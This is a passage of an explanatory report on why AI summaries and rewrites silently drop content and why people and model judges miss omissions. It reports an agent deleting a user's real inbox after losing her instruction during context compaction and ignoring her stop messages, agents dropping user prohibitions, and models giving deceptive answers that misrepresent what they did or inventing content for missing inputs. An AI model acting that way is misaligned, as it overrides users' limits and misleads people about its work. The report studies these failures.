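In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) propose that tools for summarising research report how much content they removed and how easily a reader can recover it. The title refers to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which nobody remembers the ultimate question by the time a supercomputer works out that the answer is 42.

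One formula for the value of a summary is *V* = *R* × *U* / *C*, where *R* is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, *U* is how usable the text is for the reader's purpose, and *C* is how much attention it takes to read. At first, shortening a text lowers *C* faster than *R*, so *V* rises. When the text becomes so short that it omits the conditions that make its claims valid, *U* drops sharply, and so does *V*.

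Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supply contract takes 40 minutes to read and scores 1 for both *R* and *U*, giving it a value of 1/40, or 0.025. A one-page summary that takes five minutes, keeps half the content and includes the exceptions has a value of 0.5/5, or 0.1. A five-line version takes one minute and keeps 30% of the content, but it omits the exceptions, so its *U* is only 0.05 and its value is 0.015, lower than the full contract's. The formula clarifies Spitale and Germani's argument but adds no evidence for it, because they do not measure any of these quantities.

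The length at which *U* collapses depends on the reader's question. Someone deciding whether a paper is worth reading needs only the direction of its findings, while someone writing a clinical guideline needs to know which patients they apply to. Spitale and Germani worry most about summaries made for the first use and later put to the second, as when a researcher makes a short summary to screen papers, saves it and later cites it in a guideline. Nobody made a mistake when writing the summary, so comparing it with its source would not reveal the problem. They call this a prediction, because nobody has yet followed a model's summary from one use to another. But they note that similar distortions occurred before language models. A 2009 study of citations around a single scientific claim found them in eight of nine funded grant applications.

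They propose three measures. "Coverage" is the share of claims in the summary that link to a source, which is different from the coverage of key facts. "Depth" is the effort it takes to get from a claim to the passage behind it, so a link to the right paragraph is better than a link to a 40-page report. "Warrant" is whether the passage supports the claim. Current systems do worst on warrant. In one evaluation they cite, of 14 models used as research agents, more than 94% of the links worked, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences that cited them.

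All three measures start from what is in the summary, which limits what they can recover. If the interest row in the payment table had a link to clause 9, a careful reader would follow it and find the exception for disputed sums. But if a summary of the contract never mentions who owns the moulds, there is no claim to link, and the summary can still get perfect scores. The proposal would therefore help more with half-truths than with complete omissions. To report how much content is missing, a tool would still need a list of the source's contents.

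### Compared with human summaries

People also leave things out and exaggerate. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that media coverage inflates around 30% of scientific findings. Judging a model's summary fairly therefore means comparing it with what a person would have written.

Several studies from 2023 onwards found that people preferred models' summaries to human ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found the opposite with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used five collections of material, including very long documents and texts in 24 languages. In blind comparisons, annotators ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but slightly lower than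 GPT-5.4 and Claude for coherence. They were also shorter relative to their sources, so their advantage did not come from including more text. The study collected ratings and did not count omissions, but the results suggest that models are still worse than people at choosing what to keep.

Clinical comparisons are more mixed. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital in April 2025 without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written each one. The model's summaries were less complete than the doctors', but equally correct and more concise. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. In an older study of emergency handoff notes, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the doctors' notes also did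 better, averaging 4.50 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.06 for the model's.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a common standard. They changed less of the model's text (31.5% on average) than of the text other doctors had written (44.8%). *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes. The AI scribe's notes scored higher than the clinicians' for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy means little.

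The human writers in these studies were doing different jobs. The specialists who wrote for *Journal Watch* preserved the limits of findings far better than the models did. A clinician writing up the tenth appointment of the day has less time and may well omit more than a model would. The argument that people omit things too is therefore strong only when the alternative to a model is a rushed note rather than an expert's digest.

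The alternative is often no summary. Spitale and Germani accept that even an overstated summary may be better than nothing, at least for deciding what to read. The manufacturer might never open the eight-page contract without a summary to point to the clauses that matter. But that argument only supports using the summary to find the interest clause, not relying on the summary to pay an invoice.

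## Why models drop and alter content

There are five main explanations for why models damage text. Experiments support two of them well: models copy repetitive text badly, and agents lose instructions when they compress their own history. The evidence is weaker for the other three, which are that small copying errors add up, that models replace unusual wording with common wording, and that models have learned to keep their output short.

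### Small errors across many tokens

Even a very low error rate can make damage to a document likely after repeated rewrites. Suppose a model miscopies each token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, independently of the others. One full rewrite of the 5,000-token contract then has about a 5% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Over 20 rewrites, the model copies 100,000 tokens, and the chance of at least one error rises to 63%.

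Real errors are not independent, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) points out that a model can't revise a token it has already produced, so an early mistake influences everything that follows. For example, a model copying a contract might finish clause 8 and skip to the heading of clause 10. The copy would then lack clause 9, including its exception for disputed sums, even if every later token matches the source.

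If the model still loses one token in 100,000 on average, but loses them in blocks of 50, it drops one block in every five million tokens. The chance of any loss over 20 rewrites falls from 63% to about 2%, but each loss is now a whole clause. This is closer to the pattern in DELEGATE-52, where a few bad round trips caused most of the damage.

Some tokens are also harder to get right than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates the few "key tokens" that keep a long text coherent from the rest, which are almost always correct. If a text of *n* tokens has *k* key tokens, the chance of a perfect output is about (1 − *e*ₖ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₒ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where *e*ₖ and *e*ₒ are the error rates for key and ordinary tokens.

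Suppose the contract has 40 key tokens with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and the other 4,960 have a rate of 1 in a million. The chance of at least one error is 4.4%. Adding 5,000 ordinary tokens raises it only to 4.9%, while doubling the number of key tokens instead raises it to 8.1%. Under this two-rate model, a short contract full of exceptions could be riskier than a long one without them. But the model describes long outputs in general, and it is a guess that words like "except" and "unless" would behave as key tokens in a copying job.

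How often a token goes wrong in a real rewrite is unknown, and a single error rate may not exist.

### Finding the right place to copy from

For each new token, a mechanism called attention scores the earlier tokens in the context window and draws most heavily on those with the highest scores. To copy a document, the model has to pick out the right source token every time. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model could do this. It could go by position, so that the 300th token of the copy comes from the 300th token of the source. Or it could find the last few tokens it has written in the source and copy the token that follows them.

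Copying by matching words works well for most prose, because the same run of words rarely occurs twice. But if two clauses both contain "within 30 days of receipt of the invoice", the model may continue copying from the wrong one. Copying by position would avoid this, but it is harder to learn because the distance between a token and its copy changes with the length of the document.

Wen and colleagues asked models to copy strings made of two symbols and to convert lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on many inputs that fitted easily into their context windows. Their accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. The scoring was strict, since one wrong symbol made the whole copy a failure, and the researchers chose data with repeating patterns.

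In another test, they kept each string at 1,000 symbols and varied only the repetition. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then flipped some symbols at random. The fewer they flipped, the more exact repeats the string contained, and the less often the models copied it correctly. This is good evidence that repetition itself causes errors.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models copy random letters almost flawlessly but often write too many or too few letters when copying a long run of the same one. In a row of 1,000 *a*'s, the last few letters don't show how many the model has already written, so the model can't determine when to stop.

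Neither failure is inevitable. Both groups proved that a two-layer network can in principle copy by position, at least up to some length. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards matching instead. They also trained pairs of small models that differed only in how they encode position. On one repetitive task with strings of about 1,000 symbols, the model with the standard encoding copied 21.6% of the strings correctly, while the model that also recorded each token's line and its place in that line copied all of them.

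Researchers can inspect attention in small models like these but not in GPT-5.5, so for commercial models the evidence for this explanation is the pattern of their failures. DELEGATE-52 also seems to contradict the explanation, because models preserved repetitive documents better than prose when editing. Perhaps this is because a ledger repeats its layout but not its dates and amounts, so a few tokens are enough to tell two entries apart. If so, the documents most at risk would be those with nearly identical passages, which contracts often have.

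Models do worse with long inputs even when they don't have to repeat text exactly. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier research. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) showed that models made poor use of information in the middle of a long context, and *Context Rot* (2025) found that performance fell as inputs grew, even when the relevant information was present. Both papers tested models that are now old, but DELEGATE-52 found a similar decline in GPT 5.4 with longer documents and irrelevant files.

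Similar documents can also distract a model from the right one. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test in which the AI company Seekr asked two open models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Llama 3.3 70B answered 95% correctly when the context held only the correct statement, and 85% after Seekr added statements from other years. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. The drops amount to only eight and four questions, and both models are old. Still, someone who gives a model three drafts of a contract and asks about the last one is taking the same kind of risk.

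### The pull towards likely wording

A model predicts each token partly from the text it is given and partly from patterns it learned in training. These usually favor the same token. But if a contract gives the buyer 11 days to dispute an invoice, and most contracts in the training data give 10, the model may write 10.

This would explain why a summary recorded a heart drug as given when it was only ready to be given, and why Claude corrected quotation marks while changing spellings. In both cases the output was more conventional than the source. But a model could make the same mistakes for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the doctor or interpreting "fix the spelling" too broadly.

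Laban and colleagues found lower scores for files with a varied vocabulary, such as transit and textile files, which fits this explanation because unusual words are harder to predict. The scores could also be lower because software splits rare words into more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

In Guo's experiment, models copied random letters almost perfectly, though hardly any text is less predictable. This counts against a strong version of the idea. The pull toward familiar text must therefore be weak when the source has no obvious alternative. It may be stronger when the source differs only slightly from something familiar, as 11 days does from 10. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

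### Long outputs that come out short

A rewrite stops when it reaches the model's output limit or a lower limit set by the developer. This doesn't explain what happened to the manufacturer's contract, because 5,000 tokens is only 4% of what a current Claude model can write in one request.

Training may also have taught models to be brief. Short answers take less compute to produce, and people often prefer them. If graders reward concise answers to ordinary questions, a model might carry that habit into tasks where it should keep every line. That would explain why the 1,600-line program reportedly came back at 400 to 500 lines, but we can't determine the cause from a single report.

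The closest measurement comes from research on how agents summarise their own conversations. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) increased the length of the conversation from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, and fewer of the user's instructions survived. In one set of conversations, around 90% of the instructions survived at 10,000 tokens. Keeping the length roughly fixed is reasonable for a summary, but it would be a serious fault in a conversion.

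A trained preference for brevity has the weakest support of the five explanations, and some evidence points against it. The models in Guo's experiment sometimes stopped early on repeated letters, but losing track of position explains that without any preference for brevity. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, people wrote shorter summaries than models did of the same texts. In DELEGATE-52, deletion makes up a smaller share of the damage done by stronger models, which would be unexpected if training were making models steadily briefer.

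### Agents that compress their own history

When a long job is about to fill an agent's context window, the harness usually has the model summarise the work so far, deletes the original conversation and lets the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, anything the summary leaves out does not reach the model in later steps. The agent can reopen a file, but it cannot recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation.

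*KVMem* (2026) explains why some loss is unavoidable. Because a summary is shorter than its source, two different conversations can have the same summary. Suppose one contract allows 10 days for disputing an invoice and another allows 11, and both are summarized only as "the buyer may dispute invoices in writing." An agent that later needs the number of days can't get it from the summary. A longer summary reduces the risk, but removing it would require knowing in advance which details will matter.

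This seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to do nothing until told. According to Goldman (2026), the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, then deleted the real one. In a post reproduced by Willison, Yue explains that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". The lost instruction can't fully explain the failure, because the agent kept going after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop.

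Wang and colleagues recreated the situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The instruction survived compaction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them (8%). It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30.

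In a larger test with several models and methods, only 17% of such instructions were kept on average. Wang and colleagues had inserted most of the instructions into unrelated conversations, which may have made them easier to lose. But on 126 constraints from real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer jobs. Agents had to rebuild existing programs, and three rules barred them from copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. The first compaction dropped an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt for each summary included an instruction to keep the user's constraints. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule missing from one is also missing from those that follow. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 1.76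 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Part of the increase between the first and thirtieth compactions may reflect which models were still running, if those that compacted most often also dropped the most rules.

The researchers then examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, with 269 constraints from the users. About 81% survived the next compaction. The losses were very uneven:

| Type of instruction | Share lost |
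|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to do the work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that when a model compacts its context, it keeps what it needs to continue the task and loses prohibitions because it can continue without them. This loss hardly affects the agent's test scores. For the two models with the largest context windows, scores stayed about the same however often they compacted their context, because the agents could reread their own files.

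Compaction is the best-established of the five causes, but it happens only in long sessions. A manufacturer who pastes an eight-page contract into a new chat will not trigger it.

### Why the model doesn't report the loss

A model might fail to report a missing clause because nothing in its processing marked the clause as missing. It might also have learned that appearing to finish the work earns more reward than admitting a gap. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this second argument about invented facts.

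Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 on average if it guesses and 0 if it says it doesn't know, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

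They propose telling the model how confident it should be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. For a target probability *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, or 9 points at a target of 90%. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by guessing, so it would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

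Human graders may create the same incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A grader who compares two payment tables without opening the contract would probably choose the one without a note about a possible omission. Extending the argument from questions to documents seems reasonable, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it.

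Tests with missing inputs help separate the two explanations, because a model should be able to detect that an image is absent. In a test reported in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed every image from a set of questions about charts. OpenAI classified answers as deceptive if they misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned, for instance by describing a chart that wasn't there.

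| Test | OpenAI o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers when the image was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions correctly recognised | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks it could not complete, including some that were too large or lacked an important input, and rewarded it for saying so. The large improvement suggests that rewards affect whether a model admits a problem. But the training tasks closely resembled the first three tests, and the improvement was much smaller in the last row, which comes from a benchmark designed by outside researchers.

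Other models also answer questions about images they never received. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes nearly 11,700 responses by Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions with no image attached. The models declined to answer in 82% of the responses and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

Such answers can look convincing. The Decoder reports on a study in which Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 took six tests of visual understanding without the images. They still reached 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, because they could infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions and general knowledge. A model that received only half a contract could likewise fill in much of the rest, often correctly, from its knowledge of other contracts.

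Newer models may handle obvious gaps better. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, but a model can only do this if it detects the gap. The input in the missing-image tests was never there, whereas the exception in the payment table was in the context window and disappeared during writing. It is unclear whether the model had any information about that omission that it could have reported.

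### How to separate the causes

We can only guess at the cause of a loss like the one in the payment table. The conversation was too short for compaction, and the table was far below the output limit. The model may have attended to the general rule and missed the exception, or written the kind of interest entry that most payment tables have. It may also have chosen columns for dates and rates that left no room for exceptions.

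Researchers could narrow down the causes by having a model copy the same contract many times and changing one feature at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Small independent errors | Double the contract's length with varied text | Twice as many errors, scattered evenly |
| Attention to the wrong place | Make two distant clauses nearly identical | The copy jumps from one clause to the other |
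| Pull towards likely wording | Use 10 days in some copies and 11 in others | 11 becomes 10 more often than 10 becomes 11 |
| Learned brevity | Ask for clause 9 alone, with the whole contract still in the context | Clause 9 survives more often than in a full copy |
| Compaction | Compress the conversation before the request | Losses rise sharply after compression |

After each copy, the researchers could ask whether the contract charges interest on disputed sums. A correct answer would show that the model could still find the exception in the contract, so it must have dropped the exception while writing the copy. They could then ask the model to list everything it had left out, sometimes adding that an unreported omission would be worse than a reported one. If the warning produced more accurate lists, the model must have had information about its omissions that it had not reported. If the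 lists stayed empty, the model probably had not detected its omissions.

With an open model, researchers could also examine the point where a copy first departs from the source. If the model gave "10" and "11" nearly equal probabilities, common wording may have influenced its choice. If it attended strongly to a similar clause elsewhere, it may have confused the two clauses.

The main obstacle is the number of copies needed. If 5% of copies contain an error, 100 copies would include about five with errors, too few to compare one version of the contract with another. A thousand copies of each version would include about 50, which should be enough to detect a doubling of the error rate.

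## Why the losses go unnoticed

A reader who doubts the interest rate in the payment table can check it against the contract, but nothing on the page prompts anyone to look for the omitted exception for disputed sums.

Checking for omissions is also more work. If the table has 12 cells and the contract makes 200 statements, checking the table's contents against the contract takes 12 lookups, but checking that the table is complete means deciding for each of the 200 statements whether it belongs in the table and, if so, whether it is there. An altered figure is easier to catch than an omission because the reader can see the 8% and check it, though only by opening the contract.

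This asymmetry should make omissions harder to catch than other errors, whether software or a person does the checking. There is strong evidence of this for software, but the evidence for people is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### Asking a model what is missing

The easiest way to check a model's output is to ask another model. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of this check by giving 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The original and the copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a short conventional program could have solved all 4,302 tasks by comparing the lines.

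The table gives F1 scores as percentages. Missed lines and wrongly listed lines both lower the score. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
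| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Reasoning raised Claude's average by less than 3 points and Gemini's by less than 8. It used around 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the two documents contain together. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing the document out again to find the gaps.

The same models are much better at spotting additions. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems, three models scored nearly 99.5% at finding them. Those three scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at finding missing lines. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a line from *Harry Potter* stands out in an old poem even to someone who has never seen the original. Inserting lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

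Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy cutting tends to remove several lines in a row, which a model can copy from the original without interruption, whereas scattered gaps make it stop and start. The scoring probably contributes too. A model that finds every missing line but also lists five that are still there scores 95% if 50 lines are missing and 67% if only five are. If the researchers' explanation is even partly right, one missing clause in a contract is harder for a model to detect than three missing pages, which is the opposite of what a person would find.

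The researchers then put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. They argue that models miss deletions because a deleted line leaves no token for the model's attention to score. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows where the gap is, which would help any reader. Markers aren't a practical remedy, because whoever inserts them must already know what is missing.

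All these models are now old, and a current agent could write the comparison program instead of reading for gaps. But the program works only if the surviving lines are unchanged, and a summary or a payment table rewords everything.

### Model judges and clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on this harder problem, using the notes that AI scribes draft from medical consultations. A judge reads the transcript and the note and reports any errors. In three human audits they cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes, so a judge that can't find omissions misses most of the errors.

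To test this, the researchers needed notes with a known omission. They first considered using clinicians' notes as the answer key, but when they audited 98 of these notes, every one had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. In the larger of the two collections, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. So the researchers listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and made copies with one error each. The main test had 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered.

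They built eight versions of a judge on the same GPT model. Some checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked that nothing important was missing. The versions also differed in whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and in whether they made a single judgment or combined eight.

The researchers compared the judge's verdict on each damaged note with its verdict on the intact one. With ties counted as half, the eight versions of the judge rated the damaged note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when content had been omitted, where chance is 50%. This comparison avoids the *Harry Potter* problem because the additions and alterations were plausible clinical statements.

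In real use there is no intact copy to compare with, and the results were worse without one. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the notes without one.

#### Remedies that failed and remedies that worked

Most of the obvious fixes changed how often the judges flagged notes without making them more accurate. Asking about completeness as well as accuracy caught more omissions but also produced more false alarms. Asking eight times helped slightly. The researchers also tested a judge already used in their own evaluation product, whose instructions said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% without adding false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12% of the intact notes. A program that automatically rewrote the prompts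 found no improvement that held up on new consultations.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The judge could then answer specific questions, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", instead of the general question "Is anything missing?" The researchers did this in two ways. One was a chain of separate steps that graded each fact by importance and flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. The other was a single prompt, produced by the automatic rewriting, which worked once the model had room to reason.

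| Judge | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Intact notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on accuracy and completeness, eight judgments | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight judgments | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps: list facts, then check each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt: list facts, then check each | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 180 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the share that doctors reported in the Davis trial. At the rates above, the yes-or-no judge would flag 76 of them, along with 263 notes that had nothing missing, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The single prompt would flag 66 of the 180 and 51 of the other notes. Just over half of its flags would be right, but it would miss 114 notes with an omission.

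The way a judge combines its findings matters as much as the list, because an overall quality score can hide an omission that the judge has found. With the separate steps, the judge checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact hardly changed the share it found. That share averaged 95.3% for intact notes and 92.9% for damaged ones. On consultations set aside for testing, a cut-off on each note's share caught 7.6% of omissions. The rule about critical facts used the same findings and caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

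Both methods did badly when a fact missing from one section survived elsewhere in the note, such as a result dropped from the examination findings but still mentioned in the diagnosis. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases. A careful reader would lose little in some of them, but clinicians often read only the part of a note they need.

#### How far to trust the result

The listing methods may have had an advantage, because the researchers also built the test by listing facts from transcripts. They reply that a simpler fact-listing judge, with its own prompts and list, was about as good at telling damaged notes from intact ones. They also gave a doctor ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge had produced different verdicts, without saying which method produced which. The doctor agreed with the verdict from the separate steps every time. Ten notes is a small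 sample, and the doctor was one of the paper's authors.

The finding that ordinary judges are close to useless on single notes applies to one GPT model answering without reasoning. When Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight versions on a Gemini model, both were still far better at detecting added and altered content than omissions. But one caught about 20% of the omissions while flagging between 1% and 4% of the intact notes. With reasoning, one version of the GPT judge ranked damaged notes below intact ones 67% of the time, up from 57%, but detection of added and altered content also improved, so the gap remained. The gap therefore seems to hold across these models, while the detection rates depend heavily on the model and its settings.

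The cut-offs also depend on the notes. None of those chosen on the benchmark worked on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The single prompt had given nearly every intact benchmark note 10 out of 10, so any score below 10 was a reason to flag a note. But only 56% of the real notes in which reviewers had found no error scored 10, so the same rule would have flagged the other 44%.

### Damaged documents that look right

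A judge might compare two versions of an edited document more accurately than it compares a conversation with a note. Laban and colleagues tested this on 9,851 results from DELEGATE-52. They asked GPT 5.4 to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each document had kept its meaning, and compared its ratings with the benchmark's own scores.

The correlation was 0.63 over the whole sample. But about half of the damaged documents were much shorter or longer than the originals, which makes damage easy to spot. Among those within 20% of the original length, the correlation fell to 0.47. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so the judge explained about 40% of the variance in the whole sample and 22% in the harder half. The claim that no general measure explains more than a quarter of the variance is true only of the harder half.

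That half is the relevant one for silent content loss, though, because stronger models often damage a document without changing its length. Laban and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 tended to overrate these documents because they looked like the originals. Simple measures of text overlap underrated documents with harmless changes in wording, and their correlations in the harder half were only slightly lower, at around 0.40. Judging from pictures is no easier, as GPT-5.5's poor results with screenshots of Word documents showed.

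The scoring software also makes mistakes, which may account for some of the disagreement. The researchers tested it more thoroughly than most users of a model judge test theirs, by removing known amounts of content and confirming that the scores fell in proportion.

### Why people stop checking

Psychologists were studying how people supervise unreliable machines long before language models existed, often in simulated cockpits. They distinguish complacency, which is monitoring a machine less closely because it has worked well so far, from automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

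In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated between high and low. When watching the engines was their only task, they missed few. Complacency in this experiment was therefore largely a matter of attention, since people who have other work to do stop watching a system that seems reliable.

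Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some people an aid that announced events needing a response. The aid was usually right but failed to announce a few events that the instruments clearly showed. People with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for people who never had one. Both groups had the same instruments, but people with the aid had come to treat its silence as a reason not to check them.

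A model that drops a clause without reporting it creates much the same situation. The contract is still available, just as the instruments were, but the finished table makes checking it seem unnecessary. The parallel is imperfect, because pilots are supposed to scan their instruments continuously, while people often ask for a summary so that they won't have to read the source.

#### The price of rereading

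Skipping the check can also be a reasonable decision. Suppose it takes 40 minutes to check a table against its contract, and one table in 20 has a loss. Someone who catches every loss would spend over 13 hours for each one found, and someone who catches 30% of them would spend about 44 hours. That could be worthwhile for a limit on liability, but few people would do it for a warehouse address.

Users' own experience makes checking seem less worthwhile than it is, because they count each loss they miss as a success. If a model loses content from one table in 20, there is a 38% chance that the first 19 tables are all sound. But a user who notices only 30% of losses has a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong in those 19 tables.

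#### Fluent prose

Readers often decide where to check a text by how well it is written. A colleague who was rushed or didn't understand the material leaves signs, such as a half-finished sentence, a heading with nothing under it or a sudden change of style. A model's table looks equally polished whether it includes or omits an exception from the source document. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders found recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive than those written without it, even when the GPT-4 recommendations named the wrong brand.

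A summary can also change what readers decide. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which people who read models' summaries of positive product reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The two groups read different texts and neither had to compare them, so the figures don't show whether readers noticed a change in tone. But the 32-point gap would be hard to explain if the summaries had kept the balance of the reviews.

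#### How much reviewers catch

Few studies have directly measured what people catch in text written by a model. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review them. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

This is a poor result for human review, but it doesn't show the asymmetry found in model judges. One possible reason is that doctors know what a reply to a given patient should contain, so they notice when a short message lacks an instruction. Another is that they read too quickly to catch either kind of error. The asymmetry might still appear in longer documents such as contracts, where finding an omission takes far more reading than checking a doubtful figure. Testing this would require planting both kinds of error in the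 same long documents.

Omissions are also hard to confirm once someone suspects them. Fox's team audited three commercial scribes, and a panel checked each suspected error before counting it. The panel upheld 32% of the suspected wrong doses, 25% of the suspected fabrications and 6% of the suspected omissions. Perhaps most of the suspected omissions were details that a note could properly leave out. But the researchers think their method probably undercounts omissions, and the same could be true of any error rate that relies on reviewers to notice what is missing.

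### When memory is the only source

After a meeting or a consultation there may be no document to reread, so the person checking the summary compares it with what they remember, as the doctors in the Davis trial did. That check works only if reading the summary doesn't change what they remember.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether it does. They used two almost identical animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. One clip has a stop sign at the junction, and the other has a yield sign. According to SmarterArticles' account of the study, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the video lasts 25 seconds and the collision is its only significant event.

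The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, with no speculation. Each model summarised each clip five times. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and each contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. Twelve added things that were not in the video, such as extra vehicles, and one stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

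These were summaries of video, which limits what they show about documents. A model that omits a clause from a document has that clause in its context window, whereas these models may never have recognised the collision. The test also covered only two short clips, two models and one prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was far from Google's best model at the time. The result still shows how output can look complete when it isn't, because a reader who had not seen the video would get 300 fluent words about a car at a junction and no hint of an accident.

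#### The memory experiment

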